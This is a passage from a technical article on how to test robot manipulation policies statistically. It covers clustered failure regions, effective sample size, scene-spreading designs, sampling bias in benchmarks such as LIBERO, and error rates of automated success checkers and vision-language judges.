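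Policies A and B from the earlier example both fail 2% of the time. A can fail by chance in any scene, while B always fails in the same 2% of scenes. Each has a 36% chance of getting through 50 fresh scenes without a failure. Random tests therefore miss failures because the failures are rare, not because they are clustered.

Clustering starts to matter when testers reuse scenes. Suppose a laboratory draws 50 random scenes and publishes them as a fixed task suite. If each draw has a 1% chance of landing in a failure region, the suite has a 60.5% chance of missing the region entirely. If ten laboratories then run the same policy on the suite, the chance that all ten miss the region is still 60.5%, because they all use the same scenes. If each laboratory drew its own 50 scenes, that chance would be only 0.7%. A policy that failed independently 1% of the time in every scene would also have only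 a 0.7% chance of passing all ten laboratories' tests, even on the published scenes.

Clustering also matters after the first failure, because the tester can try nearby scenes, as surrogate-model methods do, to find out how far the region extends. But a tester who has seen no failures doesn't know where to start.

### Repeated rollouts in the same scene

Setting up a new scene on a physical robot takes time, so a tester may prefer to run ten rollouts in each of 50 scenes instead of one rollout in each of 500. Two results from the same scene are correlated because they share the same p(x). Their correlation is

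ρ = Var[p(x)] / (F(1 − F)),

the share of the variance of a single result that comes from differences between scenes. It is 0 for policy A and 1 for policy B.

With *m* rollouts in each scene and *n* rollouts in total, the variance of the measured failure rate is F(1 − F)/n multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The test is therefore as precise as one with

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent rollouts, which is its *effective sample size*. For 50 scenes with ten rollouts each:

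| Correlation ρ | Effective sample size of 500 rollouts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 500 |
| 0.1 | 263 |
| 0.3 | 135 |
| 0.7 | 68 |
| 1 | 50 |

The effective sample size describes the precision of an average, not the chance of missing a failure region. If a random scene has probability p of falling in a region where the policy always fails, 50 scenes all miss that region with probability (1 − p)⁵⁰, however often the tester repeats each scene. Repeats help somewhat if the policy fails in the region only one time in five, because ten rollouts of a scene there have an 89% chance of showing at least one failure. But if the region has a probability of 1%, 50 scenes with ten rollouts each still show no failure from it 64% of the time, compared with 37% for 500 fresh scenes with one rollout each.

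*Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (Gläßer, Şikaroğlu et al., 2026) presents a benchmark designed around this problem. A random generator places doors and drawers in some compartments of a 3-by-4 IKEA shelf and leaves others empty. Each arrangement has a number that any laboratory can use to rebuild it. Laboratories share the generator rather than a fixed list of scenes, so developers can't tune a robot to the test arrangements in advance.

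The score is an average over *J* attempts at each task, then over the tasks in an arrangement, and then over *K* arrangements. Its variance is

(σ² + B/J) / K,

where σ² is the variance of the true success rate between arrangements and *B* is the part due to chance within an arrangement. With one task per arrangement, this is the same formula as before, with *J* in place of *m*, σ² = ρF(1 − F) and B = (1 − ρ)F(1 − F). However many attempts the robot makes, the variance can't fall below σ²/K, so beyond a certain point only new arrangements make the score more precise.

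Gläßer and colleagues tried this with two robots, a Boston Dynamics Spot and a Hello Robot Stretch 3, in two laboratories. The robots had to open doors and drawers by at least 10 cm. The 568 trials used only six to eight arrangements for each robot and type of task. Across all arrangements, Spot opened 88% of drawers and Stretch opened 64%. In small random subsets of the arrangements, Spot's success rate on drawers ranged from 65% to 100%, and its worst subset scored lower than Stretch's best (71%).

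They don't report ρ, but their results allow a rough estimate. The smallest difference between the robots that they could reliably detect on drawers was 23.2 percentage points, which implies a standard error of 9.3 points. If all 376 drawer trials had been independent, the standard error would have been about 4.5 points. The trials therefore gave only about as much information as a quarter as many independent trials would have, and the ratio for doors is nearly the same. If ρ was the same for both robots, it was about 0.15 for drawers and 0.26 for doors, though six to eight arrangements are too few to estimate it precisely.

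Testing both robots on the same arrangements makes the comparison more precise if they find the same ones difficult, but it does not make either robot more likely to encounter its failure regions.

Arkhangelskiy measured a related correlation in an experiment where four policies and a human operator moved spoons, towels, scissors and batteries between two bins with a Franka arm. Episodes averaged about 4.4 placements, and placement times had a within-episode correlation of 0.66 to 0.71. The divisor 1 + (m − 1)ρ from the formula above should then be 3.2 to 3.4, though the paper gives about 3.0.

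Within an episode, whether placements finish before a given time is less correlated than their completion times are. Arkhangelskiy therefore fitted the divisor to six results from the study and got 2.25, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.37. With that divisor, the 4.4 placements in an episode were worth about two independent ones. These values come from successive placements within an episode and may not apply to a design with ten rollouts per scene.

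Anything that stays the same throughout a test also makes its trials correlated. In the PhAIL study, the policy GR00T N1.6 completed 57.8% of its task when the camera and the destination bin were on the same side of the robot, and 35.6% when they were on opposite sides. If the two set-ups are equally common in use and each item counts as one trial, this difference alone gives a ρ of about 0.05. If a laboratory never moves its camera, *m* equals *n*, and the effective sample size can't exceed 1/ρ, or about 20, however many trials the laboratory runs. The PhAIL study avoided this by alternating the positions.

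### Ten failures and twelve unseen regions

Even a test that finds many failures can miss most of the failure regions. Suppose a policy fails only in 20 separate regions, where it always fails, and a random scene has a 0.1% chance of falling in each one. The policy's failure rate is 2%, so 500 random scenes produce about ten failures. The Clopper-Pearson interval for ten failures is 1.0% to 3.6%, which is a reasonable estimate of that rate.

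Each region has a 60.6% chance of containing none of the 500 scenes, so on average the test misses 12.1 of the 20 regions. About 6.1 regions contain exactly one scene, and 1.8 contain more than one. The tester would need about 6,000 scenes to have a 95% chance of sampling all 20 regions.

Suppose the developers retrain the policy until it succeeds in the eight or so regions that the test found, without changing its behavior elsewhere. Its true failure rate falls from 2% to 1.2%. On the same 500 scenes, it scores 100%. On 500 fresh scenes, it would fail about six times, each time in a region that the first test missed.

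The tester can estimate how much failure probability remains unseen without knowing how many regions exist. The *Good-Turing estimate*, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is the number of regions seen exactly once, divided by the number of draws:

unseen failure probability ≈ N₁ / n.

A region with probability *p* appears exactly once in *n* draws with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing this by *n* gives p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is almost the same as the region's average contribution to the unseen probability, p(1 − p)ⁿ. Summing over all regions shows that N₁/n estimates the total unseen probability, regardless of the number and sizes of the regions. In the example, N₁ averages about 6.1, so the estimate averages about 6.1/500, or 1.2%, which matches the true value. In a single test, N₁ typically varies by about two, and the estimate by about 0.4 percentage points.

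The method depends on the tester's ability to tell which failures belong to the same region. The estimate rises to 2% if the tester treats all ten failures as separate, and falls to zero if the tester puts them all under one label such as "dropped the object". It is also zero when a test produces no failures, and the zero-failure bound is then the better guide. Like the other formulas here, the estimate requires fresh, independent draws. It does not show where the unseen regions are.

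### Spreading the scenes out

Independent random scenes often land close together and leave gaps where a failure region can go undetected. Spreading the scenes out can reduce these gaps, but the possible gain is limited. If a region with probability *p* is equally likely to lie anywhere, *n* trials hit it with probability at most *np*, a limit they reach only if no two scenes could fall in the same region. With 50 trials and *p* = 0.1%, the limit is 5.0% and random scenes reach 4.9%. With 100 trials and *p* = 1%, the limit is 100% and random scenes reach 63%. Spreading the scenes out therefore helps most when *n* is close to 1/*p*.

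The simplest spread-out design is a regular grid, which the tester shifts by a random amount so that it doesn't favour certain positions. A *stratified* design divides scene space into equal cells and draws one random scene from each. A *Latin hypercube* of *n* scenes divides each factor's range into *n* equal parts and uses each part exactly once.

The table compares these designs for 100 trials over two factors, with every combination equally likely. The failure region covers 1% of the square of possible combinations and is either a disc or a narrow strip that spans the square parallel to one side. A strip occurs, for example, when the policy fails in a small range of brightness wherever the object stands.

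| Design | Chance of missing the disc | Chance of missing the strip |
|---|---|---|
| Independent random scenes | 37% | 37% |
| Stratified, 10 by 10 cells | 8% to 32%, depending on position | about 35% |
| Shifted 10 by 10 grid | 9% | 90% |
| Latin hypercube | about 33% | about 17% |

The grid is very good at hitting the disc but very poor at hitting the strip, because its 100 trials use only ten brightness values. The Latin hypercube uses 100 brightness values, so it usually hits the strip, but it is hardly better than random scenes at hitting the disc.

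*Low-discrepancy sequences*, such as those of Halton and Sobol, are a compromise. Discrepancy is the largest difference, over all boxes, between a box's share of the points and its share of the volume. These sequences keep it small, so they fill the square evenly, and they also use many different values of each factor. Testers can add points one at a time, whereas they must choose a grid's size in advance. But the usual versions always produce the same points, so testers should shift them at random to avoid creating another fixed suite.

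The zero-failure bound still holds for a stratified design, because stratified draws are never more likely than independent draws to miss a region. It doesn't hold for a grid, as the strip shows.

Grids need many scenes when many factors vary. The next table is for a ball-shaped failure region that fills 1% of scene space, and a grid with enough levels of every factor to hit the region wherever its centre lies.

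| Number of factors | Width of the region, as a share of each factor's range | Grid trials for a certain hit | Random trials for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 169 | 299 |
| 3 | 27% | 343 | 299 |
| 4 | 42% | 625 | 299 |
| 6 | 71% | 4,096 | 299 |
| 8 | 94% | 6,561 | 299 |

The number of random trials stays at 299 because it depends only on the region's probability. But the second column shows that with eight factors, unlike with two, a region with a probability of 1% extends across nearly the whole range of every factor. The probability of a region that is narrow in every factor falls rapidly as the number of factors grows. If the region covers a fifth of each factor's range, its probability is 4% with two factors, 0.16% with four and about 0.0003% with eight. For a 95% chance of hitting it, random testing then needs 74, about 1,900 and about 1.2 million trials, respectively.

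A failure region may depend on only a few of the factors. If the policy fails whenever two particular factors each lie within a certain fifth of their ranges, the region has a probability of 4% however many other factors vary, so random testing still needs 74 trials. A grid over all eight factors needs 256 trials with only two levels per factor, and both levels of a relevant factor could lie outside the fifth where failures occur.

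### Experience from software testing

Software testers faced this problem decades ago, because the inputs that make a program fail also tend to cluster. Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2009) review several studies of this clustering in *Adaptive Random Testing*, which has the same main title as the 2004 paper. In one study, Bishop examined faults in control functions for nuclear reactors and found that nearly every fault caused failures in one contiguous region of the inputs.

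In 1996, Chan and colleagues divided failure patterns into three types. In a *block* pattern, the failures fill one or a few compact regions. In a *strip* pattern, they form a long, narrow band, and in a *point* pattern, they are scattered in tiny spots. A disc counts as a block and a narrow ellipse as a strip, according to *Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing* (2023). Chan and colleagues argued that blocks and strips are much more common than points.

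Chen, Leung and Mak give an example of a strip-shaped failure region. A program takes two numbers *x* and *y* between 0 and 10 and should check whether x + y > 4, but the programmer has typed 3 instead of 4. The program fails only if the sum is above 3 and at most 4. These inputs form a diagonal strip that covers 3.5% of the input square. After a test at (2.2, 2.2) passes, a test at (2.1, 2.1) is a poor choice because it is so close to the first.

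Their method, *adaptive random testing*, avoids such choices. At each step, the computer draws ten random inputs and runs the one whose nearest already-tested input is farthest away. Chen, Leung and Mak tried the method on 12 numerical programs into which they had inserted errors, repeating each comparison 3,000 times. The programs failed on 0.03% to 0.18% of inputs. Adaptive random testing needed 1% to 52% fewer tests than random testing to find the first failure, and at least 34% fewer for nine of the programs. For the program with the lowest failure rate, the average fell from 3,065 tests to 1,608.

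Without information about where the failures are, a method can save at most about half of the tests that random testing needs on average. Chen, Kuo and colleagues report a proof for a tester who knows the size, shape and orientation of a failure region but not its location. The best plan is a grid of tests spaced so that the region just fits between them. If the region covers 1% of the inputs and copies of it can tile the whole space, the grid has 100 tests, and exactly one of them fails. The tester reaches it after about 50 tests on average, whereas independent random testing needs 100.

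*Adaptive random testing* (Arcuri and Briand, 2011) disputed that adaptive random testing is useful in practice. The study covered 3,727 programs with artificial errors and used almost ten trillion test cases. Calculating the distances between test cases took so long that plain random testing usually found failures sooner. In a well-known triangle-classification exercise, random testing needed only a few milliseconds. For a small test set of fixed size, adaptive random testing was only slightly more likely than random testing to find a failure. Arcuri and Briand also criticized earlier studies for using programs with unrealistically high failure rates.

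The software engineer Bertrand Meyer replied to their paper in a 2011 blog post, *Testing insights*, writing that he does not believe conclusions about testing that come from artificially inserted errors. His objection applies equally to the favourable results of Chen, Leung and Mak, who also inserted their errors. In *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2020) reviewed 140 papers from 2001 to 2017 and counted only 12 that had found real errors, compared with more than 55 that used artificial ones.

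The computing time of adaptive random testing, which Arcuri and Briand object to, hardly matters for physical robots. Choosing each of 500 scenes from ten candidates takes about 1.2 million distance calculations in total, which a computer can do in about a second, while a single trial took Liao and colleagues a minute. Huang and colleagues recommend the method in this situation, where choosing a test takes much less time than running it.

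The small gain for test sets of fixed size is a more serious problem. The limit of *np* is one likely reason for it, because when failures are rare and the test set is small, even a perfect design can hardly do better than random draws. The same limit applies to a robot tester with 50 trials and a failure region of 0.1%.

Spreading is also less useful for robot policies than for these programs, for two reasons. A program normally gives the same output for the same input, so one passed test is enough for that input, but a robot may succeed by luck inside a failure region, and the tester would then wrongly avoid the scenes around it. Robot scenes also vary in more ways, and according to Huang and colleagues, the method works best with few dimensions and a small number of compact failure regions. Of the 73 simulation studies with numerical inputs that they reviewed, 96% included tests in two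 dimensions, and each number of dimensions above four appeared in at most four studies.

A mixed design is therefore probably best for testing a robot. The tester can spread the scenes evenly over the two or three factors that matter most, such as the positions of the object and the camera, and choose the other factors at random for every trial.

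## How does the choice of test scenes bias the score?

Running more trials, or spreading them more evenly, brings the measured failure rate closer to the average over the test distribution. But if the robot meets a different mix of scenes in use, its failure rate there can differ from that average, and better sampling of the test distribution won't correct the difference.

*Random error* is the gap between the measured failure rate and *F*, the average over the test distribution. For *n* independent rollouts its typical size is √(F(1 − F)/n), so four times as many rollouts halve it. *Sampling bias* is the gap between *F* and the average over the deployment distribution *d(x)*:

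bias = ∫ p(x) (q(x) − d(x)) dx.

The number of trials does not appear in this formula. The bias is zero if the two distributions match, or if the policy fails equally often in every scene, as policy A does in the earlier example. It is large when failures cluster in scenes that are common in use but rare in the suite.

### Reweighting the results

A tester who knows both distributions can correct the bias by giving each result the weight d(x)/q(x), because

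∫ p(x) (d(x)/q(x)) q(x) dx = ∫ p(x) d(x) dx.

Here is an invented suite of 500 rollouts in three kinds of light:

| Light | Rollouts | Failures | Share of the test | Share in use | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 400 | 4 | 80% | 50% | 0.625 |
| Lamp | 90 | 9 | 18% | 30% | 1.67 |
| Low sun | 10 | 4 | 2% | 20% | 10 |

The plain failure rate is 17 out of 500, or 3.4%. The weighted rate is (4 × 0.625 + 9 × 1.67 + 4 × 10)/500, or 11.5%. Weighting corrects for the choice of scenes but makes the estimate less precise, because most of it depends on ten rollouts in low sun. The standard error is about 3.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for the plain rate. If the tester had drawn all 500 scenes in the proportions of actual use, the standard error would have been about 1.3 points.

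If the suite has no scenes in low sun, reweighting cannot correct the score, because the weight would be 0.2 divided by zero and there is no measured failure rate to apply it to. The tester knows that daylight and lamplight contribute 3.5 points to the failure rate in use. Low sun could contribute anything from 0 to 20 points, so the true rate lies between 3.5% and 23.5%, and another 10,000 rollouts in the other two kinds of light would not narrow that range. Dividing 3.5% by 0.8, the share of use that the suite covers, gives 4.4%, but this assumes that the policy fails as often in low sun as it does on average in the other two.

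LIBERO holds most factors fixed, including the camera position and lighting, so reweighting its results can't show how well a policy would do in a home where the camera is somewhere else.

### A small network with a near-perfect score

*What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough study of what conclusions these scores can support. It audits LIBERO, CALVIN, SimplerEnv, RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0, and counts 79 papers that reported LIBERO results in March 2026 alone.

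Jiang and colleagues built a policy that lacks two things readers often infer from a high LIBERO score, an understanding of instructions and broad learning from robot data. It has no language encoder and no earlier training on other robot data. It consists of DINOv2 (a general-purpose image encoder) and a small network that outputs actions, and has 0.09 billion parameters, compared with 7 billion for OpenVLA. Since each suite has only ten fixed instructions, the policy receives a learned code for the task number instead of the text.

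| LIBERO suite | Small policy | OpenVLA | Best published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 99.0% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| Object | 100.0% | 88.4% | 100.0% |
| Goal | 98.8% | 79.2% | 99.5% |
| Long | 92.4% | 53.7% | 98.8% |

These scores slightly overstate the small policy's performance, because Jiang and colleagues saved several versions during training, ran each on the test suite and reported the best. Averaged over the four suites, the best versions score 97.6% and the last ones 95.1%. Jiang and colleagues made this selection openly, to show that LIBERO has no separate validation scenes and so nothing prevents anyone from choosing a version this way.

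The same recipe does much worse on other benchmarks. It reached about 60% on RoboTwin 2.0, where the best published score is about 96%, and 18.8% on RoboCasa, where the best is 79.2%. On SimplerEnv, where the researchers did give it a text encoder, it failed every time. So the result is specific to LIBERO and, to a lesser degree, CALVIN. As Jiang and colleagues note, it also doesn't show that other high-scoring policies lack language understanding. LIBERO scores can't distinguish policies that understand language from those that don't, because every test instruction also appears in training.

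### How many claimed gains are significant?

Jiang and colleagues also examined papers that claimed to beat the previous best score. The share of claimed gains that were provably significant at the 5% level was 19.8% on LIBERO, 19.7% on SimplerEnv, 53.3% on RoboCasa and 73.7% on RoboTwin 2.0. The last two have fewer published results, so their scores lie further apart and the gains are easier to prove.

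Most papers publish only a total, but significance also depends on which scenes each policy failed. Suppose an older policy fails in 12 of 500 scenes and a newer one in 6. If the newer policy fails only where the older one also fails, their results differ in six scenes, all in the newer policy's favour. The test statistic is then about 2.4, well above the threshold of 1.64. If they have no failures in common, their results differ in 18 scenes, with 12 favouring the newer policy and 6 the older, and the statistic is only about 1.4. The published scores are 97.6% and 98.8% in both cases. Jiang and colleagues therefore counted a gain as provably significant only if every set of individual results consistent with the two totals would pass the test. Many of the other gains may be real, but the totals aren't enough to establish that.

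Publishing the result for each scene would settle most of these cases. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) does so for two pairs of policies on 1,506 scenes from LIBERO-Plus. Among the scenes with a changed camera, one pair had different results in 59, of which 31 favoured the new policy and 28 the baseline. The two policies therefore have nearly the same score, although they fail in different scenes. The other pair differed in 80 scenes, and 71 of those favoured the new policy.

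Significance only deals with random error, though. A gain can be highly significant on LIBERO's scenes and disappear when someone moves the camera.

### A narrow distribution and a sample from it

A policy can overfit a benchmark by learning either the particular stored scenes or the narrow range those scenes come from. Jiang and colleagues tested these possibilities separately.

For LIBERO, Jiang and colleagues drew new starting states from the original generator and ran each policy 10,000 times. CALVIN gives a policy five instructions in a row at a simulated table and counts how many it completes. The blocks can start in many poses during training, but the released test always uses the same ones. Jiang and colleagues widened the test's range by drawing new poses from the training range, and changed nothing else.

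| Benchmark and policy | Released scenes | Redrawn scenes |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, Spatial Forcing | 97.8% | 97.2% |
| LIBERO, SimVLA | 97.3% | 97.6% |
| LIBERO, π0.5 | 97.6% | 97.4% |
| CALVIN, X-VLA | 4.17 of 5 tasks | 3.14 of 5 tasks |
| CALVIN, GR-1 | 3.24 of 5 tasks | 2.50 of 5 tasks |
| CALVIN, RoboFlamingo | 2.37 of 5 tasks | 1.87 of 5 tasks |

The LIBERO scores moved by less than a point, which is within the noise. Even the choice of computer adds noise. When Jiang and colleagues ran an OpenVLA variant from identical scenes and seeds on two machines with different processors, the simulated states diverged in all ten tasks. In one task, the states began to differ at the first step, the camera images at step 54, and the recorded result at step 88.

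The two experiments are consistent because they change different things. Redrawing LIBERO's scenes gives a new sample from the same test distribution, so *F* stays the same and only random error can move the score, unless the policy has learned the old sample. CALVIN's redrawn poses come from a wider distribution, which changes *F*. When Jiang and colleagues drew new task sequences from CALVIN's official generator and left the poses alone, the scores also barely changed, by at most 0.11 tasks. This suggests that the policies had not simply learned the stored sample on either benchmark.

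The LIBERO result also limits how much failure could go undetected between the stored scenes, because the confidence intervals allow a true drop of at most 1.3 points for any of the three policies. This limit applies only to the few centimetres over which the generator moves objects, not to larger moves. If the new LIBERO-Object states did spread the target over its declared square, the result also suggests that these policies don't use the same shortcut as the camera-free controller that Allada and colleagues built.

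Jiang and colleagues remark that later policies lost more on CALVIN, which is true in absolute terms, but the relative losses were similar, at 25% for X-VLA, 23% for GR-1 and 21% for RoboFlamingo. This is weak evidence that newer policies fit the benchmark more closely.

Jiang and colleagues found a similar weakness in SimplerEnv's block-stacking task. When the blocks started on top of other blocks instead of on the table, X-VLA's success rate fell from 59.7% to 31.3%. The training data contains few such scenes, with 282 of its 53,192 demonstrations mentioning a tower. The test has a single fixed camera, which makes height hard to judge, and the researchers think the policies may assume that every block is on the table.

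Training on scenes close to the test scenes can also bias the score. SimplerEnv simulates a real robot, and a high score is supposed to show that a policy trained on real recordings also works in the simulation, but its rules allow any training data. Jiang and colleagues recorded 120 scripted demonstrations per task in the simulator itself, with objects within a few millimetres of the official starting positions, and trained a tiny policy for each task. Together these policies succeeded in 91 of 96 trials, compared with 92 for X-VLA, which has about 40 times as many parameters.

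### Tests that leave the training distribution

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changed LIBERO's scenes much more drastically, varying the objects' appearance, their positions, the instruction, the task or the surroundings. It tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 with 50 trials per task. Policies that had scored above 90% fell to near zero when objects were moved or the task changed slightly. On the Goal suite with moved objects, OpenVLA and π0 scored zero, while π0.5 still succeeded in 38% of rollouts.

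When Zhou and colleagues gradually increased the displacement, OpenVLA and π0 failed beyond 0.2 units and π0.5 beyond about 0.4. If the unit is the metre, 0.2 is four times the width of the squares in which LIBERO normally places its objects. In one test they removed the target bottle, and the arm still reached for its usual place and closed the gripper on air. Replacing the instruction with random letters hardly changed the movement.

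Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models under seven kinds of change. These are the success rates of π0 and of two versions of OpenVLA-OFT, an improved OpenVLA, one with a camera on the robot's wrist and one without:

| Change | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 97.1% | 95.3% |
| Camera position | 15.8% | 59.7% | 16.8% |
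| Arm's starting pose | 6.6% | 37.2% | 43.7% |
| Wording of the instruction | 61.0% | 81.5% | 73.2% |
| Lighting | 79.6% | 85.8% | 68.2% |
| Background | 78.5% | 92.4% | 92.5% |
| Image noise | 79.4% | 76.7% | 51.4% |
| Object layout | 70.4% | 77.1% | 72.3% |

OpenVLA-OFT's fairly high score with reworded instructions is misleading. Fei and colleagues found that its success rate on the Object suite hardly changed when they left the instruction blank. It almost always failed when they asked for a different object in the same scene, and the models tended to carry out the original task instead. This fits the result of Jiang and colleagues' small policy, since a policy seldom needs the instruction to pass the normal test.

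Both sets of numbers are from 2025 and no longer describe the best policies. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that its model succeeded in 87.8% of rollouts on LIBERO-Plus as a whole and 98.2% on the original scenes, while π0.5 reached 85.7% on LIBERO-Plus. When the arm started in a different pose, the ΔWAM model succeeded in 96.2% of rollouts, compared with 50.3% for the best of Fei and colleagues' ten models. The gain may reflect both real progress and adaptation to LIBERO-Plus, which is now itself a fixed suite that developers try to do well on.

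Jiang and colleagues object that these changes take the policy outside its training distribution. A drop in score may mean only that the policy generalizes poorly, not that it has overfitted to the benchmark. Zhou and colleagues say their task changes stay within the training distribution because they use objects and actions that appear in training. But a familiar bottle in a place where no demonstration had it is still a new scene, so the objection seems right for moved objects. The objection undermines the claim in *LIBERO-PRO* that high scores largely reflect memorization.

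The cause matters less to somebody who wants to use the robot. If the camera in their kitchen will be in a new position, the policy's failures with the camera there are part of its failure rate in use. Neither suite has any link to such a kitchen, because the researchers chose the kinds and sizes of change themselves. If all seven kinds of change in the table were equally common, π0 would score 55.9%. If a quarter of the scenes had a new camera position, a quarter a new arm pose and a tenth each of the others, it would score 42.5%. With 5% for each of those two kinds and 18% for each of the others, it would score 67.5%. The separate results are more useful than the total because readers can apply their own weights.

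### Scenes that disappear before the test

Selection can also happen before a policy runs. RoboTwin 2.0 builds each scene from a random seed and keeps the seed only if a scripted expert succeeds there. This removes impossible scenes, where a failure would not be evidence about the policy, but it also removes any scene that is possible but too hard for the script.

If the generator draws scene *x* with probability *q(x)* and the expert succeeds in it with probability *e(x)*, keeping only the scenes the expert solves makes the test distribution proportional to *q(x)e(x)*. Suppose the expert succeeds in 80% of generated scenes, and a policy fails in 5% of those and in half of the rest. The policy scores 95% on the test, but its success rate over all generated scenes is 86%. Reweighting the test results can't recover the difference, because scenes in which the expert always fails never appear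 in the test. Publishing the rejected seeds would at least let others check how many of those scenes a person could solve.

On a physical robot, the operator who places the objects usually filters the scenes, and π0.5's results in RoboLab showed how much a score can depend on object positions. Repeating a trial because "the object was in a silly position" has the same effect as RoboTwin's filter, but leaves no record of what was removed. Drawing the positions from a generator before the session prevents both problems.

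RoboArena instead lets evaluators at different institutions choose their own tasks and scenes for the same type of robot. They run two policies without knowing which is which and record which did better. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) reports that the original RoboArena study covered seven policies and 600 episodes at seven institutions. Letting evaluators choose the scenes brings in kitchens, desks and objects that a single laboratory would be unlikely to think of, and blind comparison keeps the evaluators from favouring a policy.

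The drawback is that nobody can write down the test distribution, because it depends on what the evaluators chose to try. Without *q(x)*, the weights can't be computed, so a success rate from RoboArena can't be converted into one for a particular factory. Comparing two policies in the same scene removes some of the problem, because a hard scene is hard for both. But if one policy is better with rigid objects and the other with cloth, the winner still depends on how often the evaluators tested each.

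### When the verdict is wrong

So far we have assumed that every success and failure is counted correctly. In simulation, a short program called a success checker decides whether the robot completed the task, and its author normally tests it on demonstrations that finish the task in the intended way. In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for other situations in which the checkers of RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo give the wrong result.

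A language model read each task's instruction and the checker's code and proposed up to four situations in which the two might disagree. It then wrote a program to create each situation in the simulator and ran the original checker on it. A second model, which never saw the code, judged from pictures whether the robot had done the task. Of 568 proposals for 142 tasks, 183 produced the predicted verdict. The second model rejected about two thirds of these, often because the situation could not arise in a real rollout. The rest revealed 61 distinct defects in 49 tasks, and two human annotators confirmed all of them.

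Forty of the defects give credit for an unfinished task. In one RoboTwin task, the checker tests whether an object is above its stand and whether the gripper has received the command to open. It reported success while the robot was still holding a computer mouse 21 cm above the stand. The other 21 defects reject a finished task. One RoboDojo checker rejects a digit 8 that the robot has placed upside down, even though the 8 looks the same either way.

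Song and colleagues then repaired the checkers and scored the same rollouts with both versions. These are the results for all 50 RoboTwin tasks, with the last column calculated from their figures:

| Policy | Failure rate, original checker | Failure rate, repaired checker | Share of failures the original missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VLA 2.0 | 6.1% | 9.2% | 35% |
| LingBot-VA | 6.9% | 10.0% | 31% |
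| Evo-1 | 31.7% | 34.5% | 11% |
| X-VLA | 35.1% | 38.4% | 10% |
| π0.5 | 53.8% | 57.7% | 8% |

With the repaired checker, failure rates rise by about 3 to 4 points for every policy, and the ranking stays the same. The increase matters little for π0.5, but the original checker missed about a third of all failures for the two best policies. Its mistakes also cluster. In the bell-pressing task, the simulator can report contact across a gap of up to 2 cm. X-VLA's success rate on that task fell from 95% to 20% after the repair, so the original checker had missed nearly an entire failure region.

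Song and colleagues report that the two versions differed on at most 9.1% of any policy's rollouts. That figure comes from ten rollouts of one policy on 11 RoboDojo tasks already known to have defects, so it doesn't apply to the whole benchmark.

The effect of wrong verdicts is easy to write down. Let *a* be the share of true failures that the checker scores as successes, and *b* the share of true successes that it scores as failures. If the true failure rate is *F*, the measured rate approaches

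M = F(1 − a) + (1 − F)b.

A perfect policy has F = 0, but its measured failure rate is *b*. This is a floor that more rollouts do not lower. On the 11 RoboDojo tasks, the original checkers rejected about 11% of the successes of Rex-M1, the highest-scoring policy there. If they rejected a perfect policy's successes at the same rate, it would appear to fail in 11% of rollouts. With known error rates, a tester can solve for the true value,

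F = (M − b) / (1 − a − b),

but any uncertainty about *b* passes straight into the answer, and dividing by 1 − a − b makes it larger.

Real robots have no simulator state to check, so some laboratories use a vision-language model to judge from the recording whether an attempt succeeded. Navasardyan and colleagues tested 13 such judges on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge labels correctly, so guessing gives 0.5. The best judge reached 0.77. No judge exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks, where success may depend on whether a peg is fully in its hole. The models they examined more closely tended to label unclear attempts as successes, which is the more dangerous error for someone looking for failures.

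Suppose a judge correctly labels 77% of successes and 77% of failures. It would report a failure rate of 23% for a perfect policy and 24.1% for one that fails 2% of the time. Distinguishing the two policies takes more than 6,000 rollouts even if the tester knows the judge's two accuracy rates exactly. If the tester estimates the accuracy on successes from 500 hand-labelled successes, that estimate has a standard error of 1.9 points, which alone gives the corrected failure rate a standard error of 3.5 points. The tester then can't reliably distinguish a true failure rate of 2% from zero, however many rollouts the judge labels. A judge biased towards labelling rollouts as successes would report fewer false failures but miss more real ones.

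Sampling bias can also affect the test of a judge. The developers of RoboFAC-7B, a model trained to detect robot failures, reported 80.6% accuracy on a set in which 79.7% of the recordings were failures. On a balanced set of 60, Navasardyan and colleagues found that it labeled all 30 failures correctly but also labeled 28 of the 30 successes as failures. All five specialized detectors did worse than the general models they were based on, though for two of them the difference was negligible.

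Cropping the video to the area that decides the outcome helps a little, raising the best judge's balanced accuracy by 2.3 points. For a policy that seldom fails, human checking remains more reliable. Testers tend to check the few rollouts scored as failures, which catches successes wrongly scored as failures but misses failures wrongly scored as successes. If a person watches 300 randomly chosen rollouts scored as successes and finds no mistakes, the rule of three puts the share of false successes below about 1%, which is still too loose a bound to confirm a failure rate of one in a thousand.

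## How can the probability and cost of rare failures be estimated?

To tell a policy that fails once in 1,000 rollouts from one that fails once in 10,000, a tester has to see some failures, and random scenes produce them very slowly. The *relative error* of a measured failure rate is its standard error divided by the true rate *F*. For *n* independent rollouts it is

√((1 − F) / (nF)).

When *F* is small, the relative error is about one over the square root of the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, or 100/*F* rollouts.

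*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Go2, a four-legged robot that fails in about 3.6 of 10,000 simulated walks over uneven ground. Plain sampling needs about 2,800 rollouts to produce one failure and about 280,000 to produce a hundred. At a minute per trial, the pace of Liao and colleagues' real-robot tests, 280,000 rollouts would take 194 days without a break. Ten failures are enough for a rough estimate of the failure rate, with a relative error of 32%, but collecting them still takes about 28,000 rollouts.

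### Testing dangerous scenes on purpose

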